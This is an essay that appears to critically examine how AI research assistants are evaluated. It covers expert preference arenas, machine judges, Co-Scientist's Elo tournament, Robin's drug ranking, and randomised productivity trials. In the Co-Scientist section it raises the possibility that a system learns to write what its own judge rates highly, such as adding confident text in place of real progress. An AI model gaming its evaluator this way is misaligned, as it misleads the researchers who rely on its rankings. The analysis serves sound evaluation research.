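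As systems improve, presentation decides more of the votes, because the errors that remain are mostly ones that raters miss. A rater may also prefer an answer that repeats the usual view over one that correctly rejects it, because the rater mistakes the correction for an error. Access to sources and more time would help raters catch the errors they miss. Mistaken beliefs are a harder problem, because a rater who already believes something has no reason to check it.

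### Five experts and 600 comparisons

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined how well experts' preferences match a more detailed assessment of the same reports. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer-science questions from real users. A language model gives each report four scores, and the benchmark averages them:

- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers.
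- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked reports by their own preference, with ties allowed. They ranked reports from three of the six systems on each question, which gave three pairwise comparisons per question and 600 across the 200 questions. Two experts judged each comparison.

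The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues say that this rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where only one expert called a tie, but half credit for all the remaining pairs would give only 77.5%. Full credit would fit the 82.9% figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs. Agreement was 73.1% when the two systems differed greatly in quality and 55.3% when the experts compared the best two.

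The benchmark and the experts ranked the systems in moderately similar orders. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 means they agree on every pair and 0 means they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on. For individual reports the correlation was only 0.25. As in Ideation Arena, disagreements over single reports largely average out. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences can be used to compare systems but not to check the assessment of a single report.

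The commercial research assistant Elicit accounts for much of the mismatch. The benchmark ranked it second and the experts ranked it fifth, and without it the system-level correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to the same format, which removes one source of bias. They suspect that the conversion also made Elicit's reports less clear than its developers intended, which could bias the comparison against it.

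Six systems are too few to give either correlation much weight. Two random rankings of six systems have about a one in seven chance of agreeing at least as closely as the two final rankings. The 0.70 correlation also makes the benchmark look better than it should, because it leaves out the system that fitted worst.

In two smaller studies, experts judged the four qualities directly before ranking the reports. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight important claims. In the near-expert study, four experts each chose five benchmark questions in or near their own area, which gave 60 pairs. In the deep-expert study, all five experts each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, which gave 75 pairs. The table shows how often the benchmark's scores matched the experts' judgment of which report won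 or whether the two tied.

| Benchmark score | Against preference, near-expert | Against preference, deep-expert | Against experts' own marks, near-expert | Against experts' own marks, deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 25.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
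| Citation recall | 43.3% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The clearest result is that the benchmark's score for answer recall, which measures coverage, matched the experts' preferences on only a quarter of pairs but matched their own marks for coverage on about 60%. The score therefore measures something that experts recognise when asked about it, but that doesn't determine which report they prefer. A system could cover more of the necessary points and gain little in a preference rating. For citation precision, the score matched the experts' marks for that quality about as often as it matched their preferences.

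The effect of expertise is much less certain. Hwang and colleagues argue that a machine judge comes closer to near-experts than to deep experts, because agreement on the average score fell from 65.0% of 60 pairs with near-experts to 57.3% of 75 pairs with deep experts. The margin of error on that difference is about ±17 percentage points, and larger if the three pairs on each question are treated as related. The deep-expert study also used different questions, added an expert, and replaced Elicit with another system.

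A follow-up gives better evidence that knowledge of the topic matters. Experts reconsidered 151 passages on whose relevance they had disagreed with the machine judge, often after seeing the judge's reasoning. In both settings they kept their own answer about 15–17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to adopt the machine's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). The test treats the 151 passages as independent, although they came from only 20 reports and a few people.

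The experts also valued different qualities. One mostly preferred the reports they had marked higher for relevance and coverage, while another's preferences followed relevance and how fully the citations supported the claims. These profiles are rough, since there were only five experts with a few questions each, but they may explain why two careful experts can rank the same reports differently.

In a separate check, 15 researchers compared 80 claims with excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the machine judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. When they disagreed, the researchers were stricter 85% of the time. The citation coefficients for SciArena and Search Arena also depend on labels from language models. If those models are similarly lenient, some of the "supporting" citations that raters rewarded didn't fully support the claims.

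### Verdicts on separate qualities

Asking raters about several qualities may not explain their preferences, because the ratings for those qualities can be highly correlated. In Ideation Arena, the ratings for novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality all correlate above 0.95 across the 24 entrants. In LitReview Arena, correlations with overall utility range from 0.90 for coverage to 0.99 for structure, and the published ratings for claim support give a correlation of 0.96.

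Zhao and colleagues infer from the LitReview Arena figures that experts value structure and research suggestions more than coverage. Ten entrants are too few to support such a fine distinction. Most of the gap between 0.99 and 0.90 comes from one model, Grok 4, which ranks eighth on overall utility but fifth on coverage. Claim support predicts overall utility just as well as research suggestions do.

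Chen and colleagues attribute their correlations to a general reasoning ability that makes a system better at everything. This is plausible, since a stronger model may well both find better gaps in the literature and design better experiments. But the same correlations would appear if raters formed an overall impression and let it influence every verdict (a halo effect). Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally good on feasibility, but raters prefer A overall 80% of the time. If raters copy their overall verdict half the time and otherwise judge feasibility fairly, A wins 65% of the feasibility votes, which gives it a 108-point Elo lead.

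In Ideation Arena, the systems whose proposals are rated most novel also have the proposals rated most feasible. This link may partly reflect a halo effect, because an unfamiliar method is usually harder to carry out. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated ideas close to their own as more feasible but less novel. Completeness could explain part of the link without any halo, since a full proposal gives a rater more evidence of both qualities.

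Raters' five verdicts on a pair sometimes differed. In Ideation Arena, they called a tie on about 11% of pairs for overall quality but 19% for significance. In LitReview Arena, raters agreed with each other far less on claim support than on overall utility, whereas agreement would have been the same on both if everyone had repeated their overall verdict. LitReview Arena also warned raters against giving too much weight to fluent writing or treating the number of citations as a measure of coverage. Its separate ratings probably contain more independent information, such as Sonar Deep Research's first place among the AI systems for research suggestions, ahead of GPT-5.2.

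System-level correlations can't separate the two explanations, because averaging hides the individual votes where the qualities diverge. A better test would have a different group of raters judge each quality. The correlations should stay high if a general ability explains them and fall if a halo does. Another test would put a known flaw into a proposal, such as an impossible dataset, and check whether its feasibility rating falls more than its other ratings. *Style Over Substance* comes close to this second test, using deliberately flawed answers and a separate Elo rating for each quality. Separate ratings considerably improved the language models' judgments, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers, perhaps because they often couldn't tell which answer was accurate.

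## Ratings in which a model replaces the expert

An Elo rating can also come from a language model's judgments. The model reads two outputs and chooses one as better, and the usual formulas turn its choices into scores. Papers call the result an Elo rating too, although it records only one model's choices. Such a rating can be very reliable, because a model can compare thousands of pairs for little money. Its validity depends on whether the model picks the outputs that experts would pick or, better still, the hypotheses that turn out to be true.

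The best-known example comes from Co-Scientist, Google's system for proposing research hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. They first released the work in February 2025, and Nature published it in May 2026.

### How Co-Scientist ranks its own hypotheses

A scientist enters a research goal, and several agents built on Gemini 2.0 work on it in a loop. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and another reviews them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. It compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner, using a simulated scientific debate of several turns for top-ranked hypotheses and a single-turn comparison for the rest.

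Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the top-ranked ones, and these compete as well. A further agent summarises what the debates and reviews have in common, and the system adds that summary to the other agents' instructions. The verdicts therefore influence which hypotheses the system writes next.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) compares this "tournament of ideas" to AlphaGo, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Unlike a game of Go, whose winner is determined by the rules, the tournament relies on Gemini to decide which idea wins. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, describes Co-Scientist as a search for hypotheses that score well with its internal judge.

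### Ratings that rise with computing time

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten equal parts and, for the hypotheses from each part, recorded the best rating and the average of the top ten. Both figures rose steadily, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

The rise shows that Gemini tends to rate the system's later hypotheses above its earlier ones. The later ones may well be better, but the same rise would appear if the system had only learned to write what Gemini rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of drugs for a nerve disease, where perhaps 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not get from the blood into the brain. With the feedback, every later review covers the problem. The system could then propose a drug that reaches the brain, which is real progress, or just add a confident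 paragraph about why the same drug should reach it. A judge that reads only the text may rate both changes highly.

For 15 of the goals, written by seven biomedical experts, the tournament also included the experts' own "best guess" answers and outputs from other models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received the highest ratings, but this is weak evidence that it outperformed the experts, because the votes came from Co-Scientist's own judge.

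Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, also ranked Co-Scientist's outputs above those of three other models. This makes it less likely that Gemini was just favoring its own style. The four rankings aren't fully independent, though. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which had panels of models predict the winners of real website experiments, warns that models on a panel can agree because they share assumptions.

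### The check against questions with known answers

To test whether higher ratings go with better answers, Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, let its answers compete, and grouped them into 50-point rating bands. Answers in the higher bands were correct more often. Easy questions could have produced this pattern, so they also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times. Among answers to the same question, higher-ranked ones were also correct more often on average. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

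The tournament does more than reward fluent writing, but one result from the same tests suggests that its judge overrates revision. A revised answer finished first on 134 of 150 questions (89%). On those questions, the best revised answers were right 75.4% of the time and the best unrevised ones 70.9%. The 95% interval for this gain of 4.5 percentage points runs from −2 to 11, so revision may not have improved accuracy at all. Revised answers may also have won more often because there were more of them.

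Success on GPQA also says little about new hypotheses, for three reasons.

The answer to a GPQA question follows from established science, much of which is in Gemini's training data. A judge can do well on these questions by favoring the answer that best fits the literature. Judging hypotheses the same way would count against correct ones that contradict the literature, and those are often the most valuable.

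Second, most of the answers on GPQA were right, whereas most new hypotheses are probably wrong. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct ideas and 20% of incorrect ones. If 70% of the ideas are correct, 90% of those it approves will be correct. If only 5% are correct, as might happen in a search for new drugs, the figure drops to 17%, even though the judge is equally skilled.

Third, GPQA has no questions about novelty or importance. Co-Scientist's reviewing agent is poor at judging novelty from memory. It gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without searching the web, and 2.38 with search.

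Gottweis and colleagues also ran a test closer to real research. They had Co-Scientist try to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology preprints, all newer than the model's training data, without access to the papers. They then measured the probability that a correct idea received a higher review score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Review scores | GPQA | Hypotheses from new preprints |
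|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 0.629 | 0.521 |
| Reviews with feedback from the tournament | 0.634 | 0.597 |

Ordinary reviews were close to useless on the new hypotheses. Feedback made them noticeably better, but still only modestly useful. These results are for review scores, and tournament ratings might do better. Even so, they show that a result on GPQA doesn't automatically carry over to research questions.

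### Eleven goals ranked by experts

The experts who had written the goals also judged outputs for 11 of them, without knowing which system had produced each one. They ranked Co-Scientist, o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Gottweis and colleagues conclude that the experts preferred Co-Scientist and that their preferences seem to match the Elo ratings. The rankings hardly support this. Co-Scientist's average rank over 11 goals was 2.36, which means that it beat its rivals in 18 of 33 implied comparisons, or 55%, a lead of about 32 Elo points. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, each system's expected average rank would have been 2.5, and the best of the four would typically have averaged about 2.1 by luck. The four systems were practically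 level in the experts' rankings, whereas the tournament had put Co-Scientist far ahead. Gottweis and colleagues do say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

In a larger exercise, nine oncologists rated 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for reusing existing drugs against cancer, and mostly approved of them. But another oncologist had already removed implausible proposals, and the exercise didn't include any from other sources.

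### Did higher-rated hypotheses do better in the laboratory?

The laboratory results are the strongest evidence that Co-Scientist can be useful. Three of the five sets concern acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer.

| Test | How the candidates were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for AML | Oncologists picked 5 from the 30 top-ranked | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence in AML | Experts picked the top 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
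| Drug combinations for AML | Co-Scientist proposed 7 | 2 of 7 worked better together in both cell lines, 4 more in one |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts picked 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs against 2 of 3 reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How certain DNA elements spread between bacteria | Top-ranked hypothesis | Matched a discovery that was not yet published |

These results are early, and some are mixed. KIRA6 was the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence. Inhibiting non-leukaemia control cells took 18 times as much KIRA6 as inhibiting one leukaemia line, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, stresses that the leukaemia treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

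None of these experiments compares top-rated hypotheses with low-rated ones. Low-rated drugs might have done much worse than three successes out of five, or about as well, since all the drugs came from a search for plausible candidates. The oncologists' choices also contributed to the result. Only the bacterial case directly tests the ranking, because the researchers already knew the correct hypothesis. Co-Scientist ranked it first, which is encouraging but is only one result.

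Some indirect evidence comes from a much larger set. Co-Scientist gave review scores from 1 to 5 to about 40,700 pairings of a drug with a type of cancer. Gottweis and colleagues compared these scores with DepMap, a public database of experiments that switch off genes in cancer cells to see which ones the cells need. Higher-scoring pairings tended to involve drugs whose target gene the cancer depends on, and the pattern is far too strong to be chance. But DepMap was public, so the model may have drawn on papers based on it. Dependence on the target gene is also only one of many conditions for a drug to work, and the scores again come from the reviews, not the tournament.

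To test the ranking directly, a laboratory could test candidates from the top and bottom without knowing which were which. If 60% of the top-rated and 30% of the low-rated candidates worked, testing about 40 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times the number of single drugs in the leukaemia experiments, but it is feasible with a cheap cell-based test.

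### Robin's ranking step

Nature published a paper on a second system, FutureHouse's Robin, on the same day. The preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes how the system searched for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin first compared ten possible disease mechanisms and chose a laboratory test that measures how well retinal cells clear away debris. It then proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them.

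Robin's ranking method is simpler than Co-Scientist's and closer to that of the expert platforms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges pairs of drug reports, and Robin fits a Bradley–Terry model to its judgments. With up to 25 candidates, Robin compares every pair. With more, it compares 300 random pairs, so each of the 30 drugs it ranked was in about 20 comparisons. Unlike the Elo updates that *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) warns about, this ranking doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

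Ghareeb and colleagues also based their judge, Claude, on expert opinion. Specialists compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another model turned their choices into instructions for Claude. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in an expert's top ten. With 30 candidates, chance alone would give 3.3. If some of the comparisons behind the instructions were also used in this check, the overlap somewhat overstates how well the judge agrees with experts on new proposals.

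When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%; chance would give 50%. Ghareeb and colleagues treat this consistency as an advantage of the judge. It makes the ranking more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the choices are good, since a judge that always chose the longer report would be perfectly consistent. The experts' 61% matters more because it suggests that they had no firm opinion about many of these pairs, which makes their top ten an unreliable standard for evaluating the judge.

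The team tested the top five candidates and followed up on one, Y-27632. Robin then used the results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug of the same type as Y-27632. In Robin's own analysis, it increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, compared with 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same data. The abstract of the Nature version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), adds a second successful drug, KL001.

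As with Co-Scientist, nobody tested the lowest-ranked drugs for comparison. Robin's second round also benefited from the first round's experiments, so its success is better evidence for combining proposals with laboratory feedback than for the ranking.

### How often machine judges match experts

Two of the voting platforms have used their votes to test models as judges. For SciArena-Eval, Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 votes in which a researcher had picked a winner, 500 from each broad discipline, and asked models to pick the better answer. The best judge, o3, matched the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 57.5%. Models that reason before answering mostly did slightly better than similar models that don't.

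In Ideation Arena-Eval, Chen and colleagues did the same with the votes on research proposals. A judge got half credit when the expert had called a tie. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 72.6% on overall quality, although it had ranked tenth at writing proposals. Most of the 14 judges scored in the low or middle 60s. The judges were weakest on feasibility, where the best reached 64.6% and only three exceeded 60%.

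These scores mean little without knowing how well a human would do, so the table adds three comparisons. SciArena's 82% is a published figure, and the other two are rough calculations.

| Strategy | SciArena-Eval | Ideation Arena-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 51% |
| Best machine judge | 65% | 73% |
| A second expert | 82% | about 67% |
| Always picking the higher-rated system | about 62% | about 73% |
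| Always picking the majority's choice | at most 90% | at most 80% |

The 67% figure is higher than Ideation Arena's raw agreement of 56.8% because it gives half credit when only one of two experts called a tie. The last row is calculated from the agreement between experts. If each expert sides with the majority with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². SciArena's agreement of 0.82 corresponds to a p of 0.9, so a judge that always chose the majority's preference would still miss one vote in ten.

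On literature questions, machine judges agree with a researcher much less often than a second researcher does. The true gap is probably more than 17 points, because the researchers' 82% agreement rate counts a tie against a win as a disagreement, while the mach judges' comparisons included no ties. On research proposals, the best machine judge predicts an expert's vote at least as well as another expert does. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that machine judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences, but on proposals other experts can't reliably do so either.

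The fourth row shows that a judge could do about as well as the best machine on both benchmarks without reading the texts, by always picking the system rated higher on the leaderboard. The machines didn't know the ratings, so they must have got their results from the texts. Still, a score of 65% or 73% doesn't show that a judge can tell one system's good answers from its bad ones. The judge in Co-Scientist's tournament needs that skill because nearly all the hypotheses it compares come from the same system.

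All the judges in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. Current models may well score higher, particularly on literature questions, where there is more room for improvement. Changing how the verdict is obtained may also help. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that scores calculated from a model's internal probabilities ranked scientific hypotheses better than the model's stated verdicts did.

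### Better at ranking systems than single answers

As with human raters, a machine that is mediocre on individual pairs can still rank systems well. *Before the Action* (2026) compared expert and machine judgments of the same 1,500 pairs of hypotheses. The two resulting rankings of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning they put 95% of pairs of systems in the same order. Tau was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53, or about 76% of pairs, in biomedicine, the field of Co-Scientist and Robin. *Before the Action* attributes the lower agreement in biomedicine to noise from mixing disciplines, but it could also mean that the machine judges biomedical hypotheses by different standards than the experts do.

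A model's votes can rank systems in much the same order as human votes and still give them different ratings. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 general chat battles with a model's. The ratings of the 20 systems changed by an average of 54 points, which *JudgeArena* calls a faithful approximation. With about 200 votes per system, chance explains part of that change. But 54 points is twice the gap between first and second place on SciArena, so a model's votes would be a poor way to choose between closely rated systems.

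### When the machine reverses the experts' order

Averaging many votes doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In LitReview Arena, experts rated the human drafts 220 points above GPT-5.2 on overall utility. When the organisers had an uncalibrated machine judge vote on the reviews, GPT-5.2 got a rating of 2490 and the human drafts got 310, near the bottom.

On the usual scale, a gap of 2,180 points means that a human draft would almost never beat GPT-5.2. A gap this large suggests a very consistent judge, since inconsistent verdicts pull ratings together. A preference for the style of AI-written text, or for qualities such as length that come with it, could explain the reversal. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, notes that language models often score AI outputs higher than people do.

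LitReview Arena's remedy was LitJudge, a judge calibrated to expert preferences, which came closer to the experts' verdicts. Robin's expert-based instructions follow the same idea. A calibrated judge needs to be tested against new expert votes, and preferably on some kinds of output it hasn't seen, such as drafts by human authors. A test that includes only AI systems can't reveal a bias against people. A judge trained to vote like experts will also repeat their mistakes, including any preference for impressive proposals that fail in practice, and only the results of actual research can correct those mistakes.

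## From a preferred answer to useful research

An end-to-end research task runs from a question to a checked result. An assistant is useful for such a task if the researcher finishes better off than they would have without it. Correct results and saved time count in its favor. Time spent checking and repairing its work, its price, and the damage from errors that nobody notices count against it. In a single unit, such as hours of work:

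net benefit = value of extra correct results + hours saved − hours of checking and repair − cost − (chance of an undetected error × damage)

Errors that a check catches take time to fix, but one that it misses can waste months of work or end up in a published paper.

Expert ratings cover only the early stages of such a task, plus some of the writing.

| Stage of a project | Where experts rate AI output |
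|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Ideation Arena, from a fixed reading list |
| Finding and reading the literature | SciArena and LitReview Arena |
| Proposing a hypothesis or method | Ideation Arena |
| Planning the study | Ideation Arena, on paper only |
| Running experiments, writing code, collecting data | None of the three |
| Analysing the data | None of the three |
| Checking the result | None of the three |
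| Writing up | LitReview Arena, for literature reviews |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe Ideation Arena's leaderboard as one of "proposal-stage expert preferences". Someone who uses a rating to choose an assistant for a whole project needs a longer argument:

1. The output that experts judged resembles what the project needs.
2. Experts' judgment of an output before anyone uses it predicts how well it works out in use.
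3. A gain at one stage of the project survives the other stages.

If all three hold, the higher-rated assistant should contribute more to the finished research. But each may hold only partly, and the link between rating and usefulness weakens with each step. If each step were a correlation of 0.7 and nothing else linked the rating to usefulness, the two would correlate at only 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

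### Does the judged output resemble what a project needs?

SciArena's comparisons resemble real use when a researcher wants a summary of the literature, because the raters asked their own questions and judged answers they would have used. The resemblance is weaker when the request is vague or the researcher needs a different kind of help.

Real requests are often too vague to grade. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the search company Perplexity built from requests to its own deep-research product. The researchers started with 1,000 difficult requests whose users had shown dissatisfaction with an answer. A language model then added details to each request, such as the user's profession, the format they wanted and the period to cover. The researchers chose to add context partly because they had seen that requests with more of it tended to succeed. The rewriting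 makes grading fairer, but the assistant no longer has to find out what the user needs. Ideation Arena's fixed instruction has the same effect.

Researchers also want kinds of help that no platform rates. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises trials at two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML, where authors received comments on their papers from a Google tool. Of the participants, 92.1% found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is a better measure of usefulness, because fixing a gap in a proof makes the result more likely to be correct. The trials did not compare the tool with others, and a rating for literature answers is weak evidence of which assistant is best at finding such gaps.

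### Scores before and after the research

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the best test of whether early judgments predict later results. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests followed up only a handful of its proposals, whereas Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out one research idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had scored all the ideas in an earlier study, before anyone carried them out.

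The ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models on seven topics, including bias, coding and factuality. Each researcher chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly gave them a human or an AI idea without revealing its source. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, or about 4,400 hours in total. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing the ideas' sources.

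| Score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure on paper, but lower on every measure after the experiments. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores, a statistically significant difference on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant for every measure in the table except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, but several reviews concern the same project. If each project is counted once, the lead could be due to chance. It is therefore safe to conclude only that the AI ideas lost the advantage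 they had on paper.

Reviewers of the original ideas often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

Some AI ideas also called for more than a researcher could deliver. One idea's plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers helped earn it high excitement scores. The researcher used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result. Another AI idea required a dataset that doesn't exist,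 the kind of flaw that Ideation Arena's raters could easily miss.

Poorer execution of the AI ideas is another possible explanation, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. But reviewers scored the two sets of projects almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, and the researchers with AI ideas reported knowing their topics slightly better.

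Within each group, an idea's score on paper barely predicted its score afterwards. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. If those correlations were exact and the scores roughly bell-shaped, the higher-scored of two ideas on paper would turn out to be the better project 47% of the time for AI ideas and 55% for human ideas. With so few ideas, the true figures could plausibly be as high as 60% and 69%. Noise in the reviews also weakens the correlations.

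An Elo rating averages many votes, so it could predict well for whole systems even when single judgments don't. But if we treat the AI agent and the human experts in this study as two systems, the average scores for the written proposals clearly favored the agent, while the finished projects did not. Ratings might predict better in a comparison of several AI systems, because their proposals are more likely to share the same weaknesses.

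The study covers only prompting research, and systems newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may plan more realistic experiments. The final scores measure experts' opinions of a short paper, not whether its result held up or helped anyone else's research.

### A preferred assistant that costs more than it saves

Suppose assistants A and B write literature reports, and experts prefer A's report 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Suppose also that the preferred report in each pair saves the researcher one hour more than the other. A's reports then save an average of 0.2 hours (0.6 − 0.4), or 12 minutes, more than B's.

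However, 10% of A's reports contain a serious error that raters don't notice, compared with 2% of B's. If each error wastes 20 hours, A's errors waste an average of 2 hours per report and B's waste 0.4. B is therefore the better choice by 1.4 hours per report, although A has the higher rating. A would be better only if each error wasted less than 2.5 hours.

Checking narrows the difference. Suppose a half-hour check catches 90% of these errors and they are quick to fix. Checking A's reports is worthwhile because it cuts the average loss from 2 hours to 0.2. Checking B's would save only 0.36 hours, less than the half hour it takes. If the researcher checks only A's reports, B is still ahead by about six minutes per report.

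More careful raters would not fix the rating. Even if they spotted all of these errors and always voted against the reports containing them, A would still win about 55% of the votes. A bad report loses one vote, whether its error wastes ten minutes or a year.

Measuring the error rates directly is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 2%, experts would have to check about 140 reports from each system thoroughly enough to find the hidden errors.

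### Do gains at one stage survive the others?

If an assistant speeds up one stage and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed-up for the whole project is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of the project's time that the stage used to take and s is how many times faster it becomes. If reading the literature takes 15% of a project and an assistant makes it twice as fast, the whole project goes about 8% faster. Even an instant literature review would make it only 18% faster.

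Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and originally took half the time, faster coding can at most double total output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with these assumptions, which may be too strict, since researchers can change how they work when code takes less time to write.

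The formula also counts only time. An answer to a literature question could save researchers a whole project's work by showing that someone has already done the planned study, while a wrong answer at that point could cause them to waste that work. Early stages can therefore matter more than their share of the hours.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These figures are medians of respondents' own estimates, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit.

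Some of the lost time may go into combining people's work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI: The AI Worked. The Research Didn't* (2026) describes a 100-minute pilot session with twelve researchers. It recommends that future studies record the time teams spend on communication, integration and verification, along with independent scores for research quality. The pilot had no group working without AI, so its problems could have come from the short deadline or unclear roles.

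AI research itself provides evidence that gains can persist through the whole research process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the estimate. The estimate also covers an entire company with its own tools, and doesn't show whether a higher-rated assistant would have helped more than a lower-rated one.

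### Believed and measured speed

Randomised trials can measure time saved without relying on users' impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each lasting about two hours, and METR used a virtual coin toss to decide whether they could use AI for each one. The measured time included any changes that reviewers asked for, so it covered some of the time spent repairing bad work.

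Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

The programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even after finishing the work, and a rater who only reads an answer has less evidence to judge by. But the trial compared AI with no AI, and people who misjudge how much a tool helps might still correctly pick the better of two tools. The slowdown is also out of date. The trial measured it with early-2025 tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and with programmers who knew their own code extremely well.

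A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, often the ones where it would have helped most. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their recorded times hard to interpret. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and trials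 with fixed tasks.

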